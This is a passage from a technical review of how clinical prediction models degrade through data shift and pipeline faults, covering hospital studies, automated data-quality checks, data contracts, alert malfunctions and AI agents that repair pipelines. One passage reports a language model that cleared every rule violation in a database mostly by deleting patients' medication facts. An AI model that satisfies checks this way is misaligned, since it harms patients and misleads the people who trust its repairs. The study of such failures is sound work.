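| 2019–20, from the warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, from the warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The top two rows share a route and differ in time, while the bottom two share the same patients and days and differ in route. The gap in AUROC therefore splits into two parts:

effect of time = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
effect of infrastructure = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016
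total gap = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The negative sign means the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, but infrastructure shift more than cancelled that gain. Ötles and colleagues suggest that changes during the pandemic made these infections easier to predict.

The Brier score rose by about 0.026, of which 0.023 came with the change of year and only 0.003 with the change of route. The paper's conclusion that infrastructure shift was the main cause therefore applies to how well the model ranks patients, but not to how accurate its predicted risks are. Those predictions were poor in both years. Only 0.7% of patients developed the infection in the live year, so predicting a 0.7% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.007.

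The gap in AUROC was also small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the results are compatible with no loss or with a loss five times the measured gap. The part due to infrastructure was not statistically significant either. A hospital using the model might still have noticed a difference, because the share of flagged patients who developed the infection fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

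### What differed between the live feed and the warehouse

Ötles and colleagues compared all 8,070 of the model's inputs for the same patients and days. Of these, 77% differed between the two routes at least once, but only 20% differed more than 1% of the time. Many of the differences made no difference to performance. To find those that did, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version and measured the AUROC again, using data from July to December 2020. It started at 0.769 and changed as follows:

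| Inputs replaced with the warehouse version | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medications from earlier hospital stays | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | −0.001 |
| Vital signs | −0.003 |

Medication history could differ between systems, although it seems like it should be the same everywhere. To cover the previous 90 days, the live system had to combine warehouse records with newer ones, and it relied on codes for the type of hospital visit, which staff can change later.

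Some of the differences were faults that the hospital could repair. For example, both routes received the same patient locations from the record system but converted them differently. Running the same conversion code on both would remove that difference.

Other differences arose because records change after staff create them. Doctors cancel or alter medication orders, and the marker for an abnormal laboratory result can appear up to a day after the result. The warehouse holds the later version, so part of the 0.783 depends on information that did not exist when the model had to predict. Repairing the live feed could not recover that part. The researchers instead changed the model to use records of drugs nurses had given, which change less than doctors' orders. They also recommend that hospitals record what the database contained at each moment, so that developers can train a model on the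 data it would have received live.

The live system also produced no scores on 10 of the 356 days because of a fault in the feed of admissions data. Of the 46 stays in which the live and warehouse scores differed most, 41 included many of these days. The missing scores made this failure easy to notice. The mismatched medication histories gave no such sign, and the researchers found them only by extracting a year of data twice.

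Two other teams that compared performance on live and stored data also found little difference. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average AUROC of the models at two German hospitals fell from 0.948 on stored data to 0.942 in live use. The genetic-test model that Kim and colleagues ran at Stanford showed no measurable drop, even though the laboratory added genes to the test during the study, which changed the outcome the model was predicting. Some strong disagreements between the model and the doctors arose because earlier mutation results were in outside records or free text, which the doctors could read but the model could not.

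### Missing data in a leukaemia model

A team in Denmark ran into a larger problem when it moved a model from a research database into a hospital record system. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which is for patients newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer. It uses 84 variables to predict whether a patient will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years.

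To prepare the data, the researchers ran the same patients' data through the model in both systems and compared the predicted risks, the model's confidence and the factors behind each prediction. Whenever these differed, they traced the difference to a variable and corrected its name or unit, until the results matched exactly.

Even so, the model received far less information about new patients than the researchers had expected:

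| Variable | Missing in the research database | Missing in the hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the disease | 0% | 72% |
| Mutation status of a key gene | 21% | 91% |
| Chromosome test | 0% | 99.5% |
| Score for daily functioning | 0.4% | 100% |

Clinicians had written most of this information in the medical record as free text, but the model could read only structured fields. For the research database, somebody had typed the values into such fields by hand.

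The share of high-risk predictions that proved correct fell from 72% in the original research test to 58%. The 58% figure comes from only about 115 patients, so the true share could be roughly 49% to 67%, a much wider range than the paper reports. Among only 31 patients whose stage and mutation status were available, the share was 94%. The share of actual events that the model caught did not fall.

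These figures cover only the quarter of predictions that the model rated as highly confident. When stage and mutation status were available, 83% of predictions got that rating. Much of the damage therefore showed up as lower confidence, and a doctor who could see the rating would have had some warning.

Unlike the newer model, the standard risk score for this leukaemia needs all five of its variables, so the researchers could calculate it for only 7 of 1,099 patients. This made the missing data obvious but left almost everyone without a score. The newer model gave every patient a prediction, which is more useful but relies on clinicians paying attention to the confidence rating.

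Agius and colleagues tested the model inside the working record system but on past patients' records, so they did not measure any effect on care. They have started a process for entering stage and mutation status in structured fields. The model's arithmetic was correct, so the fix falls to the people who create the data.

### Changes in laboratory tests at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020 to simulate deploying the model there. To detect a shift, they used a kernel test to compare the model's outputs for two groups of patients.

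Two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015. New instruments and new normal ranges are a well-known cause of problems, but the researchers detected no shift. That doesn't mean the upgrade was harmless, because they tested the model's outputs, and troponin was one of 91 inputs, so a change in it may have had too little influence to detect.

They did detect shifts at another hospital when there was a change in the number of tests for D-dimer, a marker of clotting, and brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a marker of heart failure. The results may all have been accurate, but a doctor's decision to order a test also carries information, so a new ordering habit can change what the model's inputs mean.

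The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Some other groups had larger losses, such as 0.26 for nervous system diseases after the BNP change and 0.16 for digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. These are the worst results among many groups, some of which contained few patients, so they probably exaggerate the typical loss. The paper's margins of error come from training the model five times and don't fully reflect how much the results depend on which patients were in each group.

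The kind of hospital also affected performance. A model trained at community hospitals lost 0.05 in AUROC for patients aged 65 or older when the researchers used it at academic hospitals. A model trained at academic hospitals showed no such drop at community hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both kinds of hospital, which is more than the loss Ötles and colleagues found from infrastructure.

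The researchers then simulated retraining. Updating the model when the test detected a shift worked better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic or updating it on a fixed schedule. The best version used data from the previous 60 days. Training for longer made the model forget older patterns.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect, but the size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model, which is hard to believe. Even if the updated model had scored a perfect 1.0, the unchanged one would have scored only 0.56, whereas the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnosis groups described.

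A model can also perform better in simulation than it would in live use. When a laboratory value was missing, the researchers used the patient's previous value or, if there was none, a later one, which a live system would not have.

### Shifts that the AUROC does not reveal

A model's overall AUROC can stay the same while its inputs change. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions, using 239,235 images from a hospital group near Toronto. Its AUROC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of the new disease, with some delay.

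An average over 14 existing conditions cannot establish that the shift was harmless, because it does not measure how well a model handles COVID-19, a new disease that was not among them. Kore and colleagues warn that a model could classify an unfamiliar disease as normal.

The researchers also changed the mix of patients artificially to find the smallest shift the test could detect. With 4,000 images in each batch, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients aged 65 or older only when it reached 30%. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in male patients, even a large one. A small clinic might need months to collect enough X-rays for a reliable test.

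Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained six models to predict sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, then tested them on records from later years. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year. At one hospital, however, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, while the share of patients with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. The number of patients flagged for each one with sepsis therefore rose from about 7 to about 10.

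The increase in alerts began before the pandemic. The researchers think it is linked to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. If so, staff caused more alerts by documenting more. Records also grew at the second hospital, but alerts there did not increase, so longer records cannot be the whole explanation.

An analysis that weighed correct alerts against false ones found no significant loss of clinical benefit at either hospital. It counted a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. That weighting may be right for the patient concerned, but it doesn't account for nurses learning to ignore alerts.

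### A change of diagnosis codes

In 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to the tenth for coding diagnoses and procedures, which increased the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025), Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues used 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 to study how the switch affected models that predict death in hospital.

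The researchers trained a separate model on each year and tested it on every other year. Models generally did better on years that used the same edition of the codes as their training data. The researchers had already grouped the codes from both editions into the same broad chapters of disease, but this simple translation did not solve the problem because some codes had moved to different chapters. As a result, certain kinds of illness seemed to suddenly become rarer or more common.

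The evidence that the codes caused the loss is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers grouped the years by their data and again by the models' performance, and the two groupings largely agreed. Any other lasting change at around the same time would produce the same pattern. The database also hides the exact year of admission to protect patients' privacy, so the researchers could date each admission only to within about a year.

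### One sepsis model and three definitions of sepsis

A model's measured performance depends on the outcome data as well as the inputs. Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, and each health system now trains it on its own records. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system from March to August 2024, covering 198,494 patient visits, and scored the same predictions under three accepted definitions of sepsis:

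| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC, all visits | AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Changing the definition moved the overall AUROC by up to 0.09, several times the loss that Ötles and colleagues attributed to infrastructure. Someone who compared results from two years under different definitions could mistake the difference for a data fault, or miss a real one.

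The choice of patients mattered even more. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of those patients were easy to recognise as low-risk. The Michigan patients had all been admitted to hospital, so it is misleading to compare the 0.94 under SEP-1 with the 0.63 that the Michigan team found for version 1 under a similar definition. The 0.84 is a closer comparison and still a large improvement. In a fairer test that Dutta and colleagues cite, another team scored both versions under Sepsis-3 and found an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1.

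False alarms remain common. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms under the Sepsis-3 definition, version 2 caught 82% of cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Results also vary between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems and 227,091 hospital stays.

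Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance over the study period, but that period was less than six months. The sepsis definitions also depend on upstream data, because a program identifies cases from records of blood cultures, antibiotics and organ function. If doctors started ordering fewer cultures, the number of recorded sepsis cases could fall without any change in patients' health.

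### How large the losses are, and how often the cause lies upstream

In the three comparisons of live and stored data, the overall AUROC changed by about 0.01 or less. Losses can build up over longer periods. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more sepsis case and raise seven more false alarms than in its original period. The falls of 0.1 or more in AUROC were in particular groups of patients, and most were in the simulated Toronto data.

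In these studies, upstream causes were about as common as changes in patients. The way people recorded, coded or delivered data caused the gap in ranking at Michigan and the missing values in Denmark, and probably much of the loss in Boston. COVID-19 changed the patients in the studies of sepsis alerts and chest X-rays. The Toronto laboratory shifts fall in between, because doctors changed which tests they ordered and the records accurately reflected this. These counts don't give a rate for hospitals in general, since researchers chose what to study, and only Ötles and colleagues measured how much of a loss the pipeline caused.

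Published studies probably also understate the worst failures. They mostly come from hospitals with research teams that map their data carefully, and a hospital may repair or withdraw a badly broken model before anyone evaluates it. Averages over long periods also hide short failures. If a fault made a model with an AUROC of 0.77 guess at random for one week, its AUROC for the whole year would fall only to about 0.765, a drop well within the Michigan study's margin of error.

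## Automated data checks in running pipelines

Automated checks test data for faults as it arrives, rather than a year later as the Michigan comparison did. Tools from Amazon and Google shaped how engineers write these checks. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes Amazon's Deequ, which lets engineers write tests for data the way programmers write tests for software. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) presents Google's system and argues that errors in the input can cancel out any gain from a faster or more accurate model.

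To see how the checks work, suppose that a hospital runs a sepsis score, an AI assistant that suggests antibiotics and another that summarises letters. Five things go wrong on the same day:

- The central laboratory starts reporting lactate in mg/dL and leaves the unit field empty, so a healthy 1 arrives as 9.
- A software update renames the code for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from CREA to CREA2.
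- The feed from the bedside monitors stops at 2 a.m., and the record system keeps supplying each patient's last heart rate.
- A clerk enters a penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's record.
- Someone plants a false sentence in a referral letter: "The patient stopped taking warfarin in March." Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the patient still takes it.

### Types, ranges and permitted values

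The first check compares each record with a schema, which specifies each field's type (such as a number or a date), its range of possible values, its permitted codes, and whether it may be empty. Google's system infers a first version of the schema from the training data and keeps the limits loose, for example by ruling out negative ages.

A range check with an upper limit of 50 accepts the lactate of 9. A rule requiring the unit to be mmol/L would reject it because the unit field is empty. However, about 7% of the laboratory records in the US cancer database described earlier had no unit, so the rule would also reject many good results in a hospital with similar data. A list of permitted codes catches CREA2 immediately. The old heart rates, the allergy and the letter all have a valid form, so they pass.

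Schelter and colleagues distinguish between valid values and true ones. If a shop's catalogue lists a red product as blue, the entry is valid because blue is a colour, but it is false. The allergy entry is also valid but false.

Deequ can also test rules that link two fields. For example, a rule could flag any record that shows both a penicillin allergy and recent penicillin use without a reaction. This would expose the false allergy, but only if the patient had recently taken the drug.

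Writing rules for every field takes a lot of work, but Deequ can suggest them from a sample. Schelter and colleagues used a tenth of the records in a dataset on 5,180 Twitter users to suggest rules, then tested the rules on the rest. The suggested list of ten languages covered 99.1% of the remaining records. The failed rule helped the researchers find a real inconsistency, with the same language written as "en-gb" in some records and "en-GB" in others, but the list also left out rarer languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. A hospital that built its list of codes from one month of results could likewise reject the first result of a rare test.

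### Missing, late and frozen data

A completeness check measures the share of records that contain a value. When the code for creatinine changes but the feature table still uses the old code, CREA, the share of records with a creatinine value falls to zero. The check has to run before the pipeline fills gaps with normal values, because afterwards every patient appears to have a creatinine result.

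*Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a network outage at Google that caused a sudden increase in empty values in one column.

A freshness check detects that the monitors have stopped by comparing the time of the latest measurement with the current time. A completeness check misses this because every patient still has a heart rate on record. If the monitors normally send a reading every minute, the hospital can set a five-minute limit on the age of the latest reading.

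Laboratory results need a longer limit. If 40 lactate results a day arrive at random times, they are 36 minutes apart on average. A three-hour limit would then cause a false alarm about every four days. A six-hour limit would cause one about every 18 months, but a real stoppage would go unnoticed for six hours. Doctors also order more tests at some times of day than at others, so a good limit would vary by the hour.

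*Stream DaQ* (Papastergios and Gounaris, 2025) argues that tools built for stored data handle continuous feeds badly. A nightly check finds a fault hours after it could have affected decisions, and a running average hides it among older data. If a monitor that reports once a minute sends 100,000 good readings and then 60 blank ones, the blanks make up 0.06% of all its readings but 100% of those from the past hour.

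The tool Stream DaQ checks data over short periods, such as the last five minutes, and can check each device separately. It offers more than 30 checks, including ones for feeds that have stopped or keep repeating the same value. In tests on a stream of Reddit comments, it was up to 13.8 times as fast as a version of Deequ adapted for streaming. The advantage was largest for short periods and mostly disappeared for periods of 30 minutes or more. The tests measured only speed, not how many faults Stream DaQ catches or how many false alarms it raises.

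### Comparing today's data with earlier data

Comparing daily medians catches the change of lactate unit in the earlier example, because the central laboratory's median jumps from 1.7 to about 15. Tu and colleagues describe a similar fault in Google's search ranking. A program that had recorded the age of web documents in days began recording it in hours, so a 30-day-old document had a recorded age of 720.

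Fields with categories need a different measure. Google's tool can use the largest change in any category's share as the distance. If emergency admissions rise from 60% to 63% of all admissions and no other category's share changes by more, the distance is 0.03. The tool raises an alarm if the distance exceeds the engineer's limit.

Which faults a check catches depends on the data it uses for comparison. Comparing each day's data with the previous day's catches the lactate fault only on the first day, because after that both days' values are in mg/dL. It can also miss a slow change that adds up over months. Comparing with the training data flags the fault until somebody repairs it, but also flags harmless changes, such as an older group of patients. If the hospital retrains the model on the faulty data, this comparison will stop detecting the fault, because the new training data will contain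 it too.

Such checks have improved results in production. Tu and colleagues report that Google's engineers fixed a data fault affecting recommendations in the company's app store, and that the app install rate rose by 2%.

### Limits learned from a pipeline's own history

Large companies run thousands of pipelines, so their engineers cannot set good limits for every column by hand. Tu and colleagues built a system at Microsoft that learns these limits from earlier runs. For each column, it calculates statistics such as the number of rows, the share of empty values and the mean, and proposes checks that set upper and lower limits on each statistic. The engineer sets a maximum false alarm rate, and the system adds checks one at a time until it reaches that rate. Each time, it chooses the check that catches the most additional simulated faults relative to the false alarms it may cause.

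The system uses results such as Chebyshev's inequality to limit false alarms without assuming much about the data. Under this inequality, at most 1/k² of values lie k or more standard deviations from the mean, whatever the distribution. Suppose the central laboratory's daily median lactate has averaged 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A false-alarm rate of at most 0.01% requires k = 100, so the upper limit is 1.7 + 100 × 0.1 = 11.7. The change of unit exceeds this limit, but a fault that doubled the median would not. If the hospital could assume that the medians were normally distributed, the same false-alarm rate would allow an upper limit of about 2.1.

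Tu and colleagues compared their system with more than 20 alternatives on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's pipelines, following each column through 60 runs. Their system had the best combination of precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of faults caught). Deequ and Google's tool, run with the settings recommended for each, had high precision but low recall, though engineers who tuned the settings for each column might get better results. Changes to single digits in numbers were among the hardest faults to detect because they barely affect a column's statistics.

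The faults in these tests were artificial. To measure recall, the researchers replaced a real batch with a similar column from elsewhere or inserted errors. After inspecting a sample and finding no faults, they counted every alarm on the original batches as false.

*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) used real drops in performance instead. The study covered two recommendation systems at Meta, each with a month of data and at least 20,000 inputs. Meta's pipelines already had schema checks but still had many data faults. Engineers had abandoned an earlier checking tool because they had to keep adjusting its limits.

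The GATE system calculates six statistics for each input and expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its average over the past week. It groups inputs that tend to move together so that one fault does not set off hundreds of separate alarms. It then measures how far the day's data is from that of the most similar earlier days, so an ordinary Saturday is less likely to cause an alarm just because it differs from Friday.

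Shankar and colleagues set each method to catch 90% of the days on which a model's performance dropped, then compared precision. Their best method, usually GATE, was on average 2.9 times as precise as an earlier method on the first system and 1.3 times as precise on the second. These results are weak evidence of the size of the benefit. Under the strictest definition of a drop, the first system had only about five such days in the month, so catching 90% meant catching all five. On the second system, performance dropped on between 44% and 59% of days, so raising an alarm every day would have been correct about half the time.

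GATE also helped engineers find a fault they had been unable to locate for several days. The model had more than 10,000 inputs, and most had at least one unusual statistic. But many of the inputs in the most unusual group concerned audio, which pointed to a sound-related bug.

### Data contracts

All of these checks can run after the data reaches the hospital. A data contract can stop a fault earlier by committing the producer to certain fields, units, codes and delivery times, and to giving notice before changing them. Software can test many of these commitments. Schelter and colleagues report that data producers at Amazon can adopt the checks their consumers use and withhold data that fails them.

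In the example, the laboratory would test that every lactate has the unit mmol/L before sending it, and the software vendor would announce CREA2 in advance. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) says that the owners of source systems often rename or remove columns without notice, and links the resulting failures to the lack of enforced contracts. Neither paper measures how many faults such agreements prevent.

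A laboratory also has a reason not to stop publication. Doctors need the lactate result whatever its unit, and holding it back to protect one hospital's model could harm patients. A better contract would let the laboratory send the result to doctors while marking it as unsuitable for the model.

### Which checks catch the five faults

The table assumes that the hospital checks each source separately and runs the completeness check before filling gaps.

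| Check | Lactate in mg/dL | Renamed creatinine code | Stopped heart-rate feed | False allergy | False sentence in letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and range | Only very high values | No | No | No | No |
| Permitted codes and units | If the unit is compulsory | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rule linking two fields | No | No | No | If the patient recently took penicillin safely | No |
| Completeness | No | Yes | No | No | No |
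| Freshness | No | Within hours | Within minutes | No | No |
| Comparison with yesterday | On the first day | On the first day | After the day ends, from the number of readings | No | No |
| Comparison with training data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limits learned from past runs | Yes | Yes | At the next run, from the number of readings | No | No |
| Data contract | If the laboratory tests before sending | If the vendor gives notice | No | No | No |

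None of the checks catches the false sentence, and only one might catch the false allergy. To find both errors, someone has to ask the patient or look up what the pharmacy has recently supplied.

### What to do when a check fails

The hospital also has to decide what to do with the model after an alarm. It can block the model, switch to a fallback such as a simpler rule, or let the model run with a warning. The model can also abstain, which means withholding scores only for the affected patients.

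An automated check's response can depend on how serious the fault looks. In one example, Deequ's rules give a warning if a new batch's size is more than three standard deviations from the average, and an error if it is more than four. Stream DaQ produces a continuous record of data quality that another program can use to make a model skip predictions until the data recovers.

Withholding the score is a suitable response to the stopped feed if only some monitors have failed. The screen should show that the score is unavailable because the heart rate is out of date. If the score disappears without explanation, a nurse may take the lack of an alert to mean that the patient is at low risk.

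Blocking a safety alert has a cost when the alarm is false. Suppose that a sepsis model running on sound data leads to earlier treatment for four patients a day. When it runs on faulty data, false reassurance delays treatment for one. A simple rule based on blood pressure and breathing rate helps three patients a day and is unaffected by the fault, because it does not use lactate:

| Response | Patients helped per day if the data is sound | Patients helped per day if the data is faulty |
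|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running | 4 | −1 |
| Switch it off | 0 | 0 |
| Use the simple rule | 3 | 3 |

If p is the chance that the alarm is right, keeping the model running helps 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p patients a day on average. Switching it off without a replacement is better only if p is above 80%, but replacing it with the simple rule is better if p is above 20%. An alarm that is right half the time therefore justifies changing to the rule but not just switching off the model. The thresholds depend on these invented numbers, but a good fallback always reduces the harm from a false alarm.

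The evidence from Meta does not show how much precision a hospital needs. Shankar and colleagues wanted to stop the company from retraining models on bad data. A false alarm at Meta leaves an older model in use, which gradually goes out of date, whereas a hospital that blocks a live alert may have nothing to replace it. Meta's engineers can also restore an earlier version of a model damaged by bad training data. This would not help with the lactate fault, because the earlier version would receive the same wrong values.

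### Tracing a fault to its source

Eshun and colleagues point out that the first visible symptom of corruption usually appears several steps after the cause. Engineers trace it back using lineage records, a form of provenance that lists the sources and conversions behind each table.

Suppose nurses report that the sepsis score is flagging almost everyone. The lineage record shows that the score uses the feature table, which takes lactate from an interface table of laboratory messages. An engineer compares the median lactate at each step with last week's and finds that the messages already contain the higher values, so the change happened before the data reached the hospital. With the creatinine fault, the results are present in the messages under CREA2 but missing from the feature table, so the hospital has to correct its own mapping.

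The hospital's lineage record usually ends where another organisation's systems begin. It can show that the higher values came from the laboratory, but the laboratory has to find out which of its machines or programs changed.

### Agents that diagnose and repair pipelines

AI agents can now do some of this tracing and propose a repair. Eshun and colleagues describe a loop in which software detects a fault, sorts it by urgency, diagnoses it, plans a repair, obtains approval, makes the repair, verifies the result and records what happened. They recommend fixed rules for familiar faults and language models for those that need more investigation. The paper does not test how often this design works.

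It also compares eight commercial products and finds that those that automate the most repair work require the customer's whole pipeline to run on the vendor's platform. For example, Genie ZeroOps, which Databricks announced in mid-2026, traces failures through lineage records, tests a repair on a copy of the data and applies it after a user approves, but it covers only work that runs on Databricks. A hospital's pipeline crosses laboratories, device makers and record vendors, so such a product would cover only part of it.

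An agent can name the right cause of a data fault by guessing, so *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether agents can support their diagnoses with evidence from lineage records. It contains 83 working environments, from fields such as finance and software, and 21 kinds of fault, including renamed columns and corrupted source data.

Repairs can damage correct data. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) measured this in a related task, in which language models corrected formal descriptions of logic and planning problems. When a language model diagnosed the errors, the repairs broke 11.8% of the initially correct descriptions, and broke more descriptions than they fixed. The rate was 1.3% when a conventional program diagnosed the errors.

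Those rates may not carry over to hospital data, but even a low rate matters when most records are correct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong. An agent that broke 11.8% of the correct records would add about 117 errors and could fix at most 10. An agent that broke 1.3% would still add about 13.

A repair can also satisfy every check and still be wrong. *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether small language models could correct databases that broke certain rules. In one test, Phi-4 resolved every violation, but in all but two cases it did so by deleting the fact that a person takes a medication, which is information a doctor might need.

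Pipelines that adapt automatically carry a similar risk. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (Kramer, Restat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structural changes, such as a renamed column, from semantic changes, in which a column keeps its name but its values change. Its example of a semantic change is an eye-tracking study that replaces its screen, so the old limits on where people look no longer apply. The paper proposes pipelines that detect such changes and adjust themselves. Widening the limits would be right for the new screen, but widening them for lactate would make the hospital accept the wrong unit permanently.

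One safeguard is to keep repairs away from live data until they pass a test. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes a prototype in which an agent works on a separate branch of the data, and the result must pass a verification program before it joins the main version. The protection depends on what that program tests. Suppose an agent notices the high lactates and divides every result by 9. This corrects the central laboratory's values but also changes those from the bedside blood gas machines, which still report in mmol/L, so a gravely ill patient's 9 becomes a healthy 1. The repair would pass a range check but fail a separate check on each source, because the median from the blood gas machines would suddenly fall ninefold.

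## Incident reports and case series

Incident reports cover faults that got past a system's checks and that someone later noticed. A good report can trace one error from its source to a patient, which a study of average performance cannot do. Reports can't show how common such errors are, because they leave out the faults nobody noticed and the times the system worked properly.

### Four malfunctions at a Boston hospital

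The best-documented cases are older than most clinical AI. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alerts followed rules that staff had written rather than patterns learned from data, but like a learned model they depended on codes and services maintained elsewhere. Because the hospital had built its own record system, the researchers could read the source code, question the developers and restore old backups, which investigators of a commercial product can rarely do.

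To estimate the size of each fault, the researchers fitted a trend to the daily number of alerts in normal periods, allowed for quieter weekends, and compared the result with what happened during the fault:

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Changed drug code | 39 months | 9,774 alerts missing | A demonstration that went wrong |
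| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | A graph of past alerts |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Immediate complaints from users |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Fault in an external drug classification service | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Almost immediate complaints from users |

The first and last of these faults came from upstream. Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms and often disturbs the thyroid, so the hospital wanted a yearly thyroid test for anyone who had taken it for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule, which still checked for code 40.

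Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients received the new code, but the alert would not have applied to them for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started. Over the whole period, the alert appeared 23,519 times, about 29% less often than expected.

One of the researchers found the fault by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the alert for a comparison of record systems. The alert failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it, and the team repaired it the next day. Comparing each day's alerts with the previous day's would have missed the fault because the decline was so gradual. A list of known drug codes, kept by the people responsible for the alert, would have flagged the new code, 7099, the first time a doctor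 prescribed the drug under it. Regular tests on invented patients would also have caught the fault, but only if somebody re-entered the prescriptions each time, because a test patient created before the change would have kept the old code, 40.

The antiplatelet alert recommended clot-preventing drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. It used an external classification service to identify these drugs. After its server was restarted, the service returned an empty list because of a database fault. Patients already taking aspirin then appeared to be taking no antiplatelet drug, so the alert advised doctors to prescribe one. A format check would have accepted the empty list as valid, but a check that the list was not empty would have caught the fault at once. Users complained quickly, but the teams involved needed several weeks to find the cause.

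The other two faults began inside the alert system. In one, somebody, perhaps meaning to edit a different rule, added conditions on sex and smoking status to the lead-test alert but left their values blank, so the rule could never be satisfied. Staff had to record every change in a database, but it contained no entry for that rule since 2006, and a software fault had damaged the automatic log, so the researchers had to restore backup tapes to see what had changed. The other fault came from an upgrade and was obvious because it produced reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears for a two-month-old boy.

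The two faults that removed alerts lasted for years, while the two that added alerts lasted for days or weeks. Clinicians complain about an alert that interrupts them for no reason, but have no easy way to notice one that never appears. A similar fault in an AI model would probably be harder to spot than it was at the Brigham, because losing one drug code among many inputs might only shift some scores slightly.

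The estimates are counts of alerts, not patients, and one patient can trigger the same alert several times in a single visit. Wright and colleagues did not measure how many patients missed a thyroid or lead test as a result, or whether any of them came to harm.

### Correct records and changing drug lists

The Brigham cases come from one hospital, which used a record system it built itself. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar faults across organisations and record systems. Most of the hospital information officers who answered a small survey for the 2016 paper had also seen such a fault.

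*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine faults at institutions that used commercial systems. Most arose because a list of drugs did not distinguish between the ways of taking them. One organisation's alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not already receiving any. Its list of treatments included every product containing varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. In 2021, the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the organisation's drug database, it was automatically added to the list, so smokers who used it stopped triggering the alert.

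One of the researchers found this fault after seeing a Facebook advert for the spray and wondering whether it had got into the list. At several organisations, a similar mistake suppressed advice to prescribe beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, for cardiac patients whose only beta-blocker was in eye drops for glaucoma.

Mistakes that produced unwanted alerts were easier to find. Comments that clinicians typed when dismissing these alerts revealed three of the nine faults. For example, doctors whom the system had told to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

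In the varenicline case, the patients' records were accurate, and the record system had stored the prescribed nasal spray under the right code. The problem arose because the alert's designers had used a category from an outside database, and the meaning of that category changed. Checking the patients' data could not have revealed this. The researchers recommend an automatic notice whenever a known drug appears in a new form, which would have revealed it.

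### What the 82% figure counts

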